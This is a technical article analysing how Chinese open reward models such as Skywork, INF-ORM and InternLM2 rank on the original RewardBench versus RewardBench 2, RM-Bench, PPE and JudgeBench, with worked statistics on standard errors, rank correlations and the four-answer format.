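# How Chinese open reward models rank on RewardBench 2, RM-Bench, PPE and JudgeBench

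## Reward models, the original RewardBench and the Chinese lead on it

A reward model scores answers to prompts and is usually made from a language model. Chatbot developers use the scores to train a language model towards higher-scoring answers and to pick the best of several answers. Errors in the scores harm both uses, so researchers test reward models on benchmarks, which are collections of answers already ranked by quality. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit laboratory in Seattle, published RewardBench, the first public benchmark for reward models, in 2024. From that autumn, models from Chinese developers held many of its top places, especially the Skywork series from the Beijing company Kunlun Tech. The same models rank in a different order on four later benchmarks.

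### From a pair of answers to a score

Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024) describe the usual way to train a reward model in *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling*. Annotators read a prompt with two answers and mark the better one. The developer then copies an existing language model, called the backbone, and replaces its last layer, which predicts the next word, with one that outputs a single number. The developer trains this copy on the marked pairs until it tends to give chosen answers higher numbers than rejected ones.

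The Bradley-Terry model, a formula of 1952 for ranking things from paired comparisons, connects these numbers with preferences. If answer A has score a and answer B has score b, then

P(A preferred to B) = exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b)) = 1 / (1 + exp(b − a)).

Training minimises the negative logarithm of this probability for the answer the annotator chose, which is log(1 + exp(b − a)) if that answer is A.

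The Shanghai AI Laboratory publishes an example with the 20-billion-parameter reward model from its InternLM family. A user asks for the assistant's name. One answer gives the name and offers help, and it scores 0.768. The other is just "I have no idea", and it scores −2.223. For this difference of 2.990, the formula gives a probability of 1 / (1 + exp(−2.990)), or about 95%, that a person prefers the friendly answer. If the annotator chose that answer, the loss is 0.05 and training barely changes the model. If the annotator chose the other answer, the loss is 3.04 and the gradient with respect to the score difference is about twenty times as large.

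The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so adding five to both does not change the probability. Raw scores from different reward models are therefore not comparable. The models can instead be compared by how often each one scores the better answer higher.

*Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025), a survey of the field, separates scalar reward models like the one above, which output only a number, from generative reward models, which write a critique or verdict in words. Nearly all the Chinese models that led RewardBench were scalar.

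In best-of-N selection, a language model samples N answers to one prompt, a reward model scores each, and the system keeps the answer with the highest score. The language model itself does not change. In InternLM's sample code, a 7-billion-parameter chat model drafts ten articles on the same subject, the reward model ranks them, and the program prints the top-ranked one. Picking the best of ten answers is harder than judging one pair. If a reward model were right on 95% of pairs and its mistakes were independent, it would rank a single good answer above nine worse ones only 63% of the time.

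### The design of the original RewardBench

Ai2 announced the benchmark and its public leaderboard on 20 March 2024, in Ai2's *RewardBench* (2024). It consists of 2,985 prompts, each with a chosen and a rejected answer, from 23 subsets in four groups:

- Chat, 358 pairs. Most set a strong model's answer to an everyday request against a weaker model's, for example GPT-4 Turbo against the early 7-billion-parameter model Alpaca.
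- Chat Hard, 456 pairs. Most come from LLMBar, a collection designed to fool language models that act as judges. The rejected answer often looks polished but responds to a slightly different instruction.
- Safety, 740 pairs. In most of them a refusal should beat a harmful answer. In 250 the order is reversed: the question merely contains an alarming word, and a helpful answer should beat a refusal.
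- Reasoning, 1,431 pairs. Of these, 984 set correct code against buggy code in six programming languages, and 447 set a reference solution to a mathematics problem against a wrong one.

A reward model scores the two answers separately and gets the pair right if it scores the chosen answer higher, so guessing yields 50%. Lambert and colleagues average over the pairs within each group, except in Reasoning, where they give mathematics and code equal weight. The headline score is now the mean of the four group scores. Version 0.2 of the 27-billion-parameter Skywork model, for instance, scores 96.1 on Chat, 89.9 on Chat Hard, 93.0 on Safety and 98.1 on Reasoning, for a headline score of 94.3.

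The groups differ in size but count equally, so one Chat pair moves the total about five and a half times as much as one coding pair. Early scores also differ from later ones for the same model because the 2024 paper added a fifth group, made of older test sets, at half weight. ArmoRM-Llama3-8B, the leader at that time, scored 89.0 with this group, and the same results give 90.8 without it. All scores below exclude the fifth group.

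### How much a score can wobble

A benchmark is a sample of all the pairs that its makers might have collected, and a different sample would have produced a slightly different score. The standard error measures this. For a model that gets a share p of n pairs right it is

√(p(1 − p) / n).

With p = 0.943 and n = 2,985, the standard error is 0.0042, or 0.4 percentage points. RewardBench averages four groups of unequal size, so calculating the error group by group is more exact, and gives 0.5 points. The true accuracy lies within about two standard errors of the measured accuracy 95% of the time. Fewer pairs and lower scores both widen this range. For example, a model that gets 75% right on 500 pairs has a standard error of 1.9 points.

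If the two models' results are treated as independent samples, the standard error of the difference between their scores is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors, here about 0.7 of a point. The actual error is smaller because both models are tested on the same pairs and tend to fail on the same ones, but calculating it would require the pair-by-pair results.

By this formula, some reported differences are too small to support the conclusions drawn from them. *Skywork-Reward* (Liu, Zeng et al., 2024), Kunlun's report on its first reward models, compares the Bradley-Terry loss with seven alternatives, all used to train the same backbone, and concludes that Bradley-Terry was best overall, at 93.8. But four of the alternatives scored between 93.3 and 93.7, too close to Bradley-Terry to tell which is better.

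Scores also vary for reasons other than sampling. InternLM measured 89.5 for its 20-billion-parameter reward model, while the leaderboard lists 90.2. The two available scores for the 1.8-billion-parameter version are 80.6 and 82.0.

### The models and who made them

| Reward model | Developer | Published | Size and backbone | Original RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2-Reward | Shanghai AI Laboratory | 2024 | 1.8B, 7B and 20B, from InternLM2-Chat | 82.0, 87.6, 90.2 |
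| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, v0.1 and v0.2 | Kunlun Tech | 2024 | 8B, from Meta's Llama 3.1 | 92.5, 93.1 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, v0.1 and v0.2 | Kunlun Tech | 2024 | 27B, from Google's Gemma 2 | 93.8, 94.3 |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | INF Tech | 2024 | 70B, from Meta's Llama 3.1 | 95.1 |
| WorldPM-72B-UltraFeedback | Qwen group, Alibaba | 2025 | 72B | none found |
| POLAR | Shanghai AI Laboratory (InternLM) | 2025 | 7B | none found |
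| Skywork-V2, eight models | Kunlun Tech | July 2025 | 0.6B to 8B, from Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and Llama 3.2 | 85.2 to 97.8 |

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), the paper on Kunlun's second generation of reward models, lists the scores together. Kunlun is thus both a competitor and the main source for comparisons across benchmarks, so scores measured by others deserve more trust where they exist.

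The Shanghai laboratory trained its reward model on 2.4 million preference pairs in English and Chinese, some labelled by people and some by AI. According to the *InternLM2 Technical Report* (2024), the model also receives a different system prompt for each kind of preference, so that one model can judge both poetry and code. InternLM left these system prompts out when it ran RewardBench, to keep the comparison fair. Kunlun trained its first generation on only about 80,000 pairs, all selected from public collections, then retrained it as v0.2 without several thousand pairs whose prompts overlapped with RewardBench. It used 26 million pairs for Skywork-V2.

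*Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025), which introduced POLAR, also describes WorldPM. The Qwen group trained WorldPM first on 15 million pairs from public internet forums and then on 100,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset. Unlike the others, POLAR scores an answer by its consistency with a reference answer, as InternLM's *POLAR 7B Base* explains.

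This section counts a reward model as Chinese if its developer is Chinese, because the developer chooses the preference data and the training method that turn a language model into a reward model. The backbone often comes from a different country. Both first-generation Skywork models count as Chinese although their backbones are American, and so does INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B, which the Chinese company INF Tech trained as a reward model. Starling-RM-34B does not count, because the American start-up Nexusflow published it, although its backbone is Yi 34B, a Chinese language model. Under this rule, a high score for a Skywork model also reflects the work Meta or Google did on the backbone.

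### The lead, from mid-2024 to mid-2025

Chinese models did not lead RewardBench at first. Lambert and colleagues tested more than 80 models for their 2024 paper, and ArmoRM was well ahead of the other open models. The Chinese model InternLM2-20B then joined the leading group with a score of 90.2, behind ArmoRM and larger models from Nvidia and Salesforce.

Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, from Kunlun's first generation of reward models, scored 93.8 on RewardBench, passing Salesforce's 70-billion-parameter judge (92.7) and Nvidia's Nemotron-4-340B (92.2). Ai2 had not verified the Salesforce or Nvidia score. Most of Skywork's lead came from the Chat Hard category, where it scored 91.4 and the next best model, Nvidia's, scored 87.1.

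NVIDIA's new model was first on 1 October 2024, with 94.1 against 93.8 for Skywork, according to the comparison in NVIDIA's *Llama 3.1 Nemotron 70B Reward*. Another Kunlun model, the generative Skywork-Critic-Llama-3.1-70B, was fourth with 93.3. Kunlun's v0.2 then scored 94.3, and Liu and colleagues reported in October that the Skywork-Reward series held first and seventh place.

By December 2024, the top two models on the original RewardBench were both Chinese. INF Tech's INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B, published under the name infly, was first at 95.1, and Skywork's v0.2 was second at 94.3. INF Tech ran the official test script on its own machines. It made its model by averaging the weights of two models it had trained, which scored 94.3 and 94.4.

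The leaderboard was similar in mid-2025, though it had grown to 166 models. The Skywork-V2 paper describes its top as mainly Skywork models and their derivatives. In the paper's own tests, its new 8-billion-parameter model scored 96.4 and an experimental variant scored 97.8.

Every change in first place during 2024 was by less than two standard errors of the difference, or about 1.4 points. The 0.8-point gap between INF-ORM and Skywork's v0.2 corresponds to about 24 of the 2,985 pairs. These margins are too small to say with confidence which of the leading models was best. The gap to the older models is far larger than chance would produce, with Skywork's v0.2 scoring 4.1 points above InternLM2-20B.

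Liu and colleagues found that 16 of the top 20 models shared a base model or were trained on very similar data. They list INF-ORM among the models trained on such data. Much of the Chinese lead, and a good part of the competition, therefore traces back to one company's recipe.

### Four later benchmarks

By then the original RewardBench had little room left at the top. A database entry, Stanford AIMS Lab's *RewardBench*, marks it as saturated, and Liu and colleagues found that gains between roughly 80 and the low 90s often brought no gain on newer tests. Four of those tests matter here:

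- RewardBench 2, Ai2's successor of 2025, mostly requires a model to score one correct answer above three wrong ones, on new prompts written by people.
- RM-Bench tests whether a model notices small errors of content even when the wrong answer is better presented.
- Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE) tests agreement with about 16,000 human votes in its Preference half, and in its Correctness half the ability to pick out answers that a checker has confirmed as right.
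- JudgeBench tests whether a model can tell a correct answer from an incorrect one on difficult questions of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming.

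## Ranks of 24 open reward models on the old and the new benchmarks

The appendix to Liu and colleagues' Skywork-V2 paper lists scores for 24 earlier open reward models on the original RewardBench and all the later benchmarks. The paper groups them as Bradley-Terry models, although a few, such as ArmoRM, work somewhat differently. Sorting the 24 by score on each benchmark shows which models keep their rank across benchmarks.

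### Where the Chinese models rank

Eight of the 24 models come from Kunlun, INF Tech and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Each cell below gives a model's rank among the 24, then its score in brackets. An equals sign marks a tie.

| Reward model | Original RewardBench | RewardBench 2 | PPE Preference | PPE Correctness | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 1 (95.1) | 3 (76.5) | 1= (64.2) | 1 (64.4) | 1 (75.4) | 1 (70.2) |
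| Skywork-Gemma-27B v0.2 | 4 (94.3) | 5 (75.3) | 3 (63.6) | 8 (61.9) | 17 (67.6) | 2 (66.5) |
| Skywork-Gemma-27B v0.1 | 6 (93.8) | 4 (75.8) | 17 (60.3) | 16 (60.1) | 16 (68.5) | 4 (65.2) |
| Skywork-Llama-8B v0.2 | 7= (93.1) | 9 (71.8) | 8 (62.2) | 7 (62.5) | 24 (64.7) | 14 (62.9) |
| Skywork-Llama-8B v0.1 | 11 (92.5) | 7 (73.1) | 9= (62.1) | 14= (60.3) | 7 (71.8) | 18 (62.0) |
| InternLM2-20B | 14 (90.2) | 21 (56.3) | 14 (61.0) | 5 (63.0) | 5 (72.1) | 5 (64.3) |
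| InternLM2-7B | 17 (87.6) | 22 (53.4) | 9= (62.1) | 17= (60.0) | 18= (67.1) | 21 (59.4) |
| InternLM2-1.8B | 22 (82.0) | 24 (39.0) | 22 (57.3) | 24 (53.6) | 21= (66.2) | 22 (59.0) |

INF-ORM keeps its lead, ranking first or joint first on every benchmark except RewardBench 2, where it trails the two joint leaders by 0.2 points. It is one of only two 70-billion-parameter models in the list, and the other, Nvidia's Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B, does nearly as well.

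The first-generation Skywork models keep their ranks on RewardBench 2, but their ranks vary widely on the other benchmarks. Version 0.2 of the 27-billion-parameter model is second on JudgeBench and seventeenth on RM-Bench. InternLM2-20B falls from fourteenth to twenty-first on RewardBench 2 but is fifth on PPE Correctness, RM-Bench and JudgeBench. The smaller InternLM2 models mostly stay near the bottom.

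On RM-Bench, InternLM2-20B climbs nine places. Three of the four Skywork models drop ten or more places, and the fourth, Skywork-Llama-8B v0.1, climbs four.

Most of the middle ranks on JudgeBench mean little, because places 2 to 18 lie within 4.5 points of each other and each score has a standard error of nearly 3 points. The error is this large because the benchmark has only 350 pairs, and Liu and colleagues give its four categories equal weight although one has just 42 pairs.

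PPE Preference is far larger and has a standard error of about 0.4 points, so differences of two or three points exceed sampling error. Two versions of the same Skywork model, which Kunlun trained on almost the same data, rank third and seventeenth on it, 3.3 points apart.

Liu and colleagues also average each model's scores over seven benchmarks, these six and RMB, a test of helpful and harmless answers. INF-ORM leads this average with 73.8, and Skywork models are third, fifth and sixth. But the average includes the original RewardBench. Also, scores on RewardBench 2 span 38 points, compared with 11 to 13 on each of the other four later tests shown here, so doing well on RewardBench 2 raises a model's average far more than doing well on RM-Bench. InternLM2-20B is fifth on three benchmarks but ties for fifteenth in the average.

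### How much of the old order carries over

Spearman's rank correlation summarises all 24 movements in one number. Take each model's rank on the two benchmarks, subtract one from the other to get d, and square it. With n models,

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1)).

The squared rank differences between the original RewardBench and RewardBench 2 add up to 241, so ρ = 1 − 1,446 / 13,800, or 0.90. For PPE Preference they add up to 1,934.5, so ρ is 0.16. Tied models each get the average of their ranks, and the values below include the small correction for ties.

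| Rank correlation of the original RewardBench with | All 24 models | Without QRM-Gemma-2-27B | The other 11 models above 91 on the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.61 |
| JudgeBench | 0.47 | 0.63 | 0.87 |
| PPE Correctness | 0.46 | 0.60 | 0.78 |
| RM-Bench | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| PPE Preference | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.63 |

With 24 models, two unrelated rankings would produce a correlation beyond ±0.41 about 5% of the time. The correlations for RM-Bench and PPE Preference across all 24 models are within that margin, so they are compatible with no relation. The true margin is probably wider, because many of the models share a backbone or training data and so are not independent.

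The 24 models rank in a similar order on RewardBench 2 and the old benchmark, but their order on the other four new benchmarks differs much more from the old one. QRM-Gemma-2-27B alone accounts for a good part of that difference.

### Did QRM-Gemma-2-27B really collapse?

QRM-Gemma-2-27B ranks third on the original RewardBench and joint first on RewardBench 2, but last on PPE Preference and JudgeBench and second to last on PPE Correctness and RM-Bench. It accounts for more than a third of the sum of squared rank differences between the original RewardBench and JudgeBench (441 of 1,218.5), and for between 23% and 32% of the sum for each of PPE Preference, PPE Correctness and RM-Bench. Removing it raises the original RewardBench's rank correlation with each of these four benchmarks by 0.12 to 0.16.

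The split between its good and bad results is suspicious. Its high score on the original RewardBench comes from a public leaderboard. Kunlun very probably copied its RewardBench 2 score from Ai2's paper on that benchmark, *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), which reports the same 76.7 and category scores within a tenth of a point. Kunlun seems to have measured the low scores itself: 52.3 and 54.8 on the two halves of PPE, 53.4 on RMB and 57.5 on JudgeBench. A model that usually picks the right answer out of four on RewardBench 2 should score well above chance when choosing between two.

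A loading error would explain this. If the software fails to load some of a model's weights, or formats the conversation differently from the training data, the model still outputs scores, but they measure quality less accurately. QRM models may also be easier to run incorrectly because they use quantile regression, which estimates a distribution of rewards instead of a single number.

The model still scores 65.9 on RM-Bench, well above chance, which is evidence against a complete failure. Some of its weakness on human votes may also be genuine, because QRM-Llama3.1-8B-v2, a smaller model of the same family, is next to last on PPE Preference with 57.2, although it is third on RM-Bench.

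A partial loading fault is the more likely explanation, but only rerunning the model could confirm it. Until then, the correlations that exclude the model are the better guide. The doubt also affects one of Kunlun's conclusions, that changing the loss function did not improve the 27-billion-parameter Gemma models. Liu and colleagues argue this because Skywork's v0.2 has a higher average than every such variant. QRM-Gemma supports their argument most clearly, with an average of 65.0 against Skywork's 71.2, but another variant, LDL-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, is only 0.2 points behind Skywork.

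### The order among the leading models

A correlation over a wide range of models can be high just because strong models beat weak ones on every benchmark. The Chinese lead was among the highest-scoring models, so the last column of the table above gives the correlations for those alone. Twelve of the 24 models score above 91 on the original RewardBench, and the column covers eleven of them, leaving out QRM-Gemma.

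Among the eleven leading models, the old order mostly holds on JudgeBench (a correlation of 0.87) and PPE Correctness (0.78). The correlation for RewardBench 2 falls to 0.61, so much of its agreement with its predecessor comes from separating strong models from weak ones. On RM-Bench the correlation is 0.14, and the old order is gone. With eleven models, chance alone produces a correlation of about 0.6 one time in twenty, so only the JudgeBench and PPE Correctness results are clearly more than luck.

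PPE Preference also agrees more closely with the old benchmark among the leading models, at 0.63. Its overall figure is low largely because some models that were weak on the old benchmark are good at predicting human votes. Starling-RM-34B rises from last to sixth, and FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM, an 8-billion-parameter model from 2024, rises from nineteenth to fifth.

The rank changes on RM-Bench are concentrated in fewer models. Four account for 62% of the squared rank differences: QRM-Gemma, both versions of Skywork-Gemma-27B and Skywork-Llama-8B v0.2. The last three are Skywork models, and Liu and colleagues count QRM-Gemma as a Skywork derivative. Whether these models really fell in rank depends on whether Kunlun's RM-Bench figures are right.

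### Checking Kunlun's figures against the benchmark authors' own

Kunlun stood to benefit if its new models outscored these 24, but it had less obvious reason to favor some of the 24 over others. If anything, low scores for its own first-generation models would make the second generation look better. Mistakes in the scores are a more ordinary risk, and three of the benchmark papers allow a partial check.

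Seven of the 24 models appear in the main RewardBench 2 results of Malik and colleagues, with the same averages as in Kunlun's table. This confirms that Kunlun reported Ai2's results faithfully, but it is of limited use as a check on the scores themselves because both sets of figures probably come from the same measurements.

RM-Bench gives a real comparison. Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *RM-Bench*, are a different team, from Fudan, Tsinghua and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology. Eleven models appear both in their top 20 and in Kunlun's table:

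| Reward model | RM-Bench authors | Kunlun | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Llama-8B v0.1 | 70.1 | 71.8 | +1.7 |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | 70.0 | 72.0 | +2.0 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 69.0 | 71.3 | +2.3 |
| InternLM2-20B | 68.3 | 72.1 | +3.8 |
| GRM-llama3-8B-distill | 67.4 | 70.3 | +2.9 |
| GRM-Llama3-8B-rewardmodel-ft | 67.3 | 69.9 | +2.6 |
| InternLM2-7B | 67.1 | 67.1 | 0 |
| FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM | 67.0 | 70.5 | +3.5 |
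| Eurus-RM-7b | 65.9 | 69.0 | +3.1 |
| BTRM-Qwen2-7B | 64.9 | 69.4 | +4.5 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 63.5 | 66.9 | +3.4 |

Ten of the eleven models score higher in Kunlun's table. A shift this consistent is more likely to come from a revised set of questions or a different scoring script than from mistakes with individual models. It matters little for ranking, since the two orders have a correlation of 0.83, but nobody should mix scores from the two papers.

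The largest change near the top is to InternLM2-20B, which is fourth of these eleven models in the RM-Bench paper and first in Kunlun's results. Skywork-Llama-8B v0.1 is first in the paper's ranking. Most of InternLM2-20B's gain comes from the hard comparisons, where the wrong answer has the more elaborate presentation. It scores 50.7 on these in the paper and 62.8 in Kunlun's results. Adding the median shift of the other ten models to its overall score of 68.3 in the paper would put it at about 71. It would then have risen from fourteenth among the 24 to eighth or ninth, instead of to fifth.

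For these eleven models, the original RewardBench ranking also agrees much more closely with the RM-Bench results. Its rank correlation is 0.90 with the scores published by RM-Bench and 0.75 with Kunlun's. Part of this may be selection, because a top 20 leaves out models that did badly. None of the four models responsible for most of the reordering is among the eleven. RM-Bench's top 20 omits Skywork-Gemma-27B, which was either not tested or scored below 62.7, the lowest score on the list, so only Kunlun's figures show how far it fell.

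Skywork-Llama-8B v0.2's last place on RM-Bench looks like a mistake. RM-Bench averages scores from three levels of difficulty. The right answer is presented more elaborately in easy comparisons, both answers have the same style in normal ones, and the wrong answer is presented more elaborately in hard ones. Kunlun reports scores of 70.5 on easy, 74.2 on normal and 49.3 on hard for this model. Every other model in that breakdown scores higher on easy than on normal. A bias toward elaborate answers would explain the low score on hard, but it should also raise the score on easy.

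RM-Bench reports scores for v0.1 of 89.0 on easy, 74.7 on normal and 46.6 on hard. v0.2 has nearly the same normal and hard scores, but its easy score is 70.5. If that score were 89.0, v0.2 would average 70.8 and rank tenth. If this correction is right and QRM-Gemma is also left out, the correlation between the original RewardBench and RM-Bench rises to about 0.6. The two 27-billion-parameter Skywork models would still be near the bottom, so the order of the leaders would still change.

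On JudgeBench, the two sources mostly agree. *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) covers four of the 24 models. It reports accuracy over all 350 pairs, so its figures must be converted to Kunlun's equal average of the four categories before they can be compared. After conversion, Skywork-Gemma-27B v0.1 scores 65.0 against Kunlun's 65.2, Skywork-Llama-8B v0.1 scores 62.5 against 62.0, and InternLM2-7B scores 59.8 against 59.4.

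InternLM2-20B is again the exception, at 62.0 against 64.3. The difference is smaller than one standard error, but the lower score would put the model about seventeenth instead of fifth. The choice of average also matters. Tan and colleagues report 63.4% for it over all pairs, which is second among the five reward models they tested and three pairs behind Skywork-Gemma-27B. Its fifth place is therefore weak evidence that InternLM2-20B is good at JudgeBench.

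None of these three papers scores the 24 models on PPE, so both PPE columns depend on Kunlun's measurements. Malik and colleagues at Ai2 provide an indirect check. They trained 17 reward models and tested them on the original RewardBench, RewardBench 2, RM-Bench and both halves of PPE. The models' scores on the original RewardBench had correlations of 0.94 to 0.98 with their scores on the other benchmarks, which seems to contradict Kunlun's results.

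But Ai2 had deliberately made three of the 17 bad by training them on preference pairs with the labels reversed. One of them scores 21.9 on the original RewardBench. Including models that do badly on every test raises the correlation, even if the tests rank the usable models differently. Ranking only the other 14 gives correlations of 0.93 for RewardBench 2, 0.68 for PPE Correctness, 0.66 for RM-Bench and 0.41 for PPE Preference.

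These values are a little higher than those from Kunlun's table when QRM-Gemma is left out, and they put the four benchmarks in the same order. Ai2's models are all 8-billion-parameter Llama models, so their scores cannot be used to check whether the large Skywork models really fall in rank on RM-Bench. The scores do support the broader pattern, and Kunlun had no part in producing them. A model's rank on the original RewardBench predicts its rank on RewardBench 2 well, its ranks on PPE Correctness and RM-Bench less well, and its agreement with human votes poorly.

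## RewardBench 2: one correct answer among four

On the original RewardBench, version 0.2 of the 27-billion-parameter Skywork model scores 94.3 and InternLM2-20B scores 90.2. On RewardBench 2 they score 75.3 and 56.3, which widens the gap from about four points to 19. For the new version, Ai2 gave most prompts four answers instead of two and replaced nearly all the material. The effect of the extra answers can be estimated arithmetically, and the rest of the drop can be attributed to the new material.

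### Prompts, answers and checks

Most earlier benchmarks for reward models took their prompts from public tests of language models. Developers also use those tests to judge the chatbots they train with a reward model, so a good result on both could reflect familiarity with the questions. Malik and colleagues therefore took about 70% of their prompts from unreleased conversations in WildChat, a project that collects real chatbot conversations with users' consent. They started with about 3,000 prompts, checked them for overlap with twenty widely used tests, and kept 1,865 after reviewing them by hand.

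| Domain | Prompts | What the correct answer does | How Ai2 checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Avoids factual errors | Two language models had to agree |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | Obeys an exact constraint | Small programs tested the constraint, then people read each item |
| Math | 183 | Reaches the right result | Majority vote among sampled answers, then people read each item |
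| Safety | 450 | Declines a request it should not fulfil | GPT-4o applied written rules, then people read each item |
| Focus | 495 | Responds to the question asked | People checked the method but not every item |
| Ties | 102 | Gives any one of several right answers | People wrote and checked the items |

In Factuality, some wrong answers contain mistakes a language model made on its own, and others contain mistakes Ai2 told a model to insert. Reward models missed the natural mistakes more often. GPT-4o first sorted the answers into accurate and inaccurate ones. Claude 3.7 Sonnet then picked the most accurate answer in each set of four, and Ai2 dropped the roughly 30% of items on which the two models disagreed.

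For Precise instruction following, Ai2 took ordinary prompts and added a constraint to each, such as ending every sentence with an emoji. All four answers come from the same language model. If they came from different models, a poor answer might obey the constraint while an excellent one ignored it, and it would not be obvious which should rank higher.

The wrong answers in Focus respond to a slightly different question. For example, one prompt asks for the reasons for and against using the atomic bomb in 1945, and the three wrong answers cover the bomb's effects on international relations, the environment and public opinion. Most of the Chat Hard group in the original RewardBench works in a similar way.

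Each Safety item has one answer that declines the request and three that comply, so a reward model that always preferred refusals would score very well. The original RewardBench included 250 pairs that penalised this preference.

Malik and colleagues also found that reward models slightly prefer text written by the model they were built on. To limit this effect, the benchmark uses answers from 20 language models. Neither Gemma nor InternLM is among them, so this preference cannot explain why the Skywork models built on Gemma score so much higher than InternLM2-20B.

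### Scoring, and the special case of Ties

In five of the six domains, a reward model scores each of the four answers separately and gets the item right if the correct answer has the highest score. Random guessing would get 25% of these items right. The overall score is the average of the six domain scores, regardless of how many items each domain contains, so one item in Precise instruction following affects it three times as much as one in Focus.

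Ties works differently because its prompts have several right answers. One prompt asks for a color of the rainbow. Suppose a reward model gives red 3.0, green 2.8 and violet 2.5, and gives the wrong answers brown and pink 1.0 and 0.4. Two conditions matter:

- Every right answer must score above every wrong one. Here the lowest right answer has 2.5 and the highest wrong one has 1.0, so the model passes.
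- The gap between right and wrong answers must be larger than the spread among the right ones. Taking the gap as the distance from violet to brown, it is 1.5. The spread from red to violet is 0.5, so the model passes again.

A second model gives red 6.0 and leaves the other scores unchanged. It still ranks every right answer above the wrong ones, but the spread is now 3.5, so it fails the second condition. A chatbot trained with this model would learn to say "red" more strongly than it learned to avoid "brown". A third model that scored violet at 0.8, below brown, would fail both conditions.

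The Ties score is a weighted combination of the two results, but Malik and colleagues do not give the weights. If a Ties question has three right answers and two wrong ones, a random order puts all the right ones on top only one time in ten. The average score from guessing across all six domains is therefore about 21% or 22%.

For a model that scores around 75, the standard error of the average is roughly 1.2 points, more than twice that of the original benchmark. Most of the error comes from the three small domains. INF-ORM's 1.2-point lead over Skywork-Gemma-27B v0.2 is too small to be meaningful, but Skywork-Gemma's 19-point lead over InternLM2-20B is far too large to be chance.

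Language models prompted to act as judges need a different procedure. Ai2 tries two methods, asking the judge to choose the best of the four answers or to rate each from 1 to 10, and reports the higher score. Under the rating method, a judge that gives the correct answer and one wrong answer the same top rating earns half a point. These scores can change a lot. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) lists Gemini 2.5 Pro at 67.8, a score copied from Ai2's leaderboard, but Malik and colleagues' paper now lists it at 79.5.

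Other researchers often change the test further, so scores reported as RewardBench 2 may come from different tests. *RM-OPD* (2026) uses only the 633 items in Math and Safety. *VERA* (2026) ignores the margins in Ties and counts only the selected answer, and notes that this makes its averages incomparable with Ai2's. *Open Rubric System* (2026) has a judge compare the correct answer with each wrong one in both orders, and counts a win only if the correct answer beats them all.

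### How much of the drop comes from the format

A model that is right on a share p of pairs now has to be right three times on the same prompt. If the three comparisons were independent, the probability of success would be

p × p × p = p³.

For Skywork-Gemma-27B v0.2, p is 0.943 and p³ is 0.839; for InternLM2-20B, they are 0.902 and 0.734. The format would then account for about half of the points each model lost (10.4 of 19.0 for Skywork and 16.8 of 33.9 for InternLM).

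But the comparisons are not independent, because all three use the same score for the correct answer. If that score happens to be high, the answer will probably win all three. Guessing shows the problem clearly. A model that assigns random scores wins half of its pairs, and cubing this gives 12.5%, when the true figure is 25%. The correct answer beats the first rival half the time. Having done so, it beats the second two times in three, and then the third three times in four:

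1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/4.

The prompts also differ in difficulty. On a subject the reward model handles poorly, it may score all three wrong answers above the correct one, and on an easy subject it will score none of them above it. For the same number of mistakes, a model fails fewer items when the mistakes cluster on the same prompts than when they are spread evenly.

A better estimate treats the scores as draws from bell curves of equal width, with the correct answer's curve centered on a higher score. The model's accuracy on pairs determines the distance between the curves. This estimate correctly gives 25% for random guessing, and it predicts a smaller drop in accuracy than p³ does.

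| | Skywork-Gemma-27B v0.2 | InternLM2-20B |
|---|---|---|
| Original RewardBench, two answers | 94.3 | 90.2 |
| Four answers, bell curves | 86.7 | 78.5 |
| Four answers, independent comparisons | 83.9 | 73.4 |
| Four answers, no two mistakes on one prompt | 82.9 | 70.6 |
| RewardBench 2, observed | 75.3 | 56.3 |

The fourth row shows the worst case, in which each mistake falls in a different item, so the share of failed items is three times the share of failed pairs. Even then, the format explains at most 11.4 points of the Skywork model's 19.0-point drop and 19.6 of InternLM's 33.9. The new material must account for at least 7.6 points for Skywork and 14.3 for InternLM. On the bell-curve estimate, it accounts for 11 and 22 points.

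The four-answer format also widens the gap between InternLM and Skywork, from 4.1 points on pairs to between 8 and 12, depending on the row. So a good part of InternLM's fall relative to Skywork would have happened even if Ai2 had kept the old questions and added two more wrong answers to each.

These estimates apply a single accuracy to the whole benchmark, although both benchmarks average over domains. Cubing each of the four group scores from the original RewardBench before averaging changes the estimates little, giving 84.1 for the Skywork model and 75.5 for InternLM2-20B.

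For a rough comparison, *Beyond Rubrics* (Yue, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested three general-purpose language models as prompted judges on both benchmarks, leaving out Ties. Qwen3-4B fell from 80.4 to 55.8, Qwen3-8B from 82.4 to 57.0 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash from 89.7 to 68.3. Cubing the first score gives p³ predictions of 51.9, 55.9 and 72.1, and all three models scored within four points of them. The Skywork model scored nearly nine points below its prediction, and InternLM2-20B scored seventeen below.

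The old benchmark seems to have overstated the quality of the trained reward models more than that of the general-purpose judges, which fits Malik and colleagues' suspicion that developers had tuned their models to it. The comparison is rough, though, because a prompted judge can read all four answers together. The judges' agreement with p³ may also be partly luck, since their scores in individual domains vary widely.

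### Where the Skywork models gain and lose points

Malik and colleagues list 21 leading models by domain. Seven are Skywork models, three from the first generation and four from Skywork-V2, and one of the V2 models leads the list with 84.1. The list also includes INF-ORM, but no InternLM model, no POLAR and no reward model made by Qwen, although one model from the American company Contextual AI uses a Qwen backbone.

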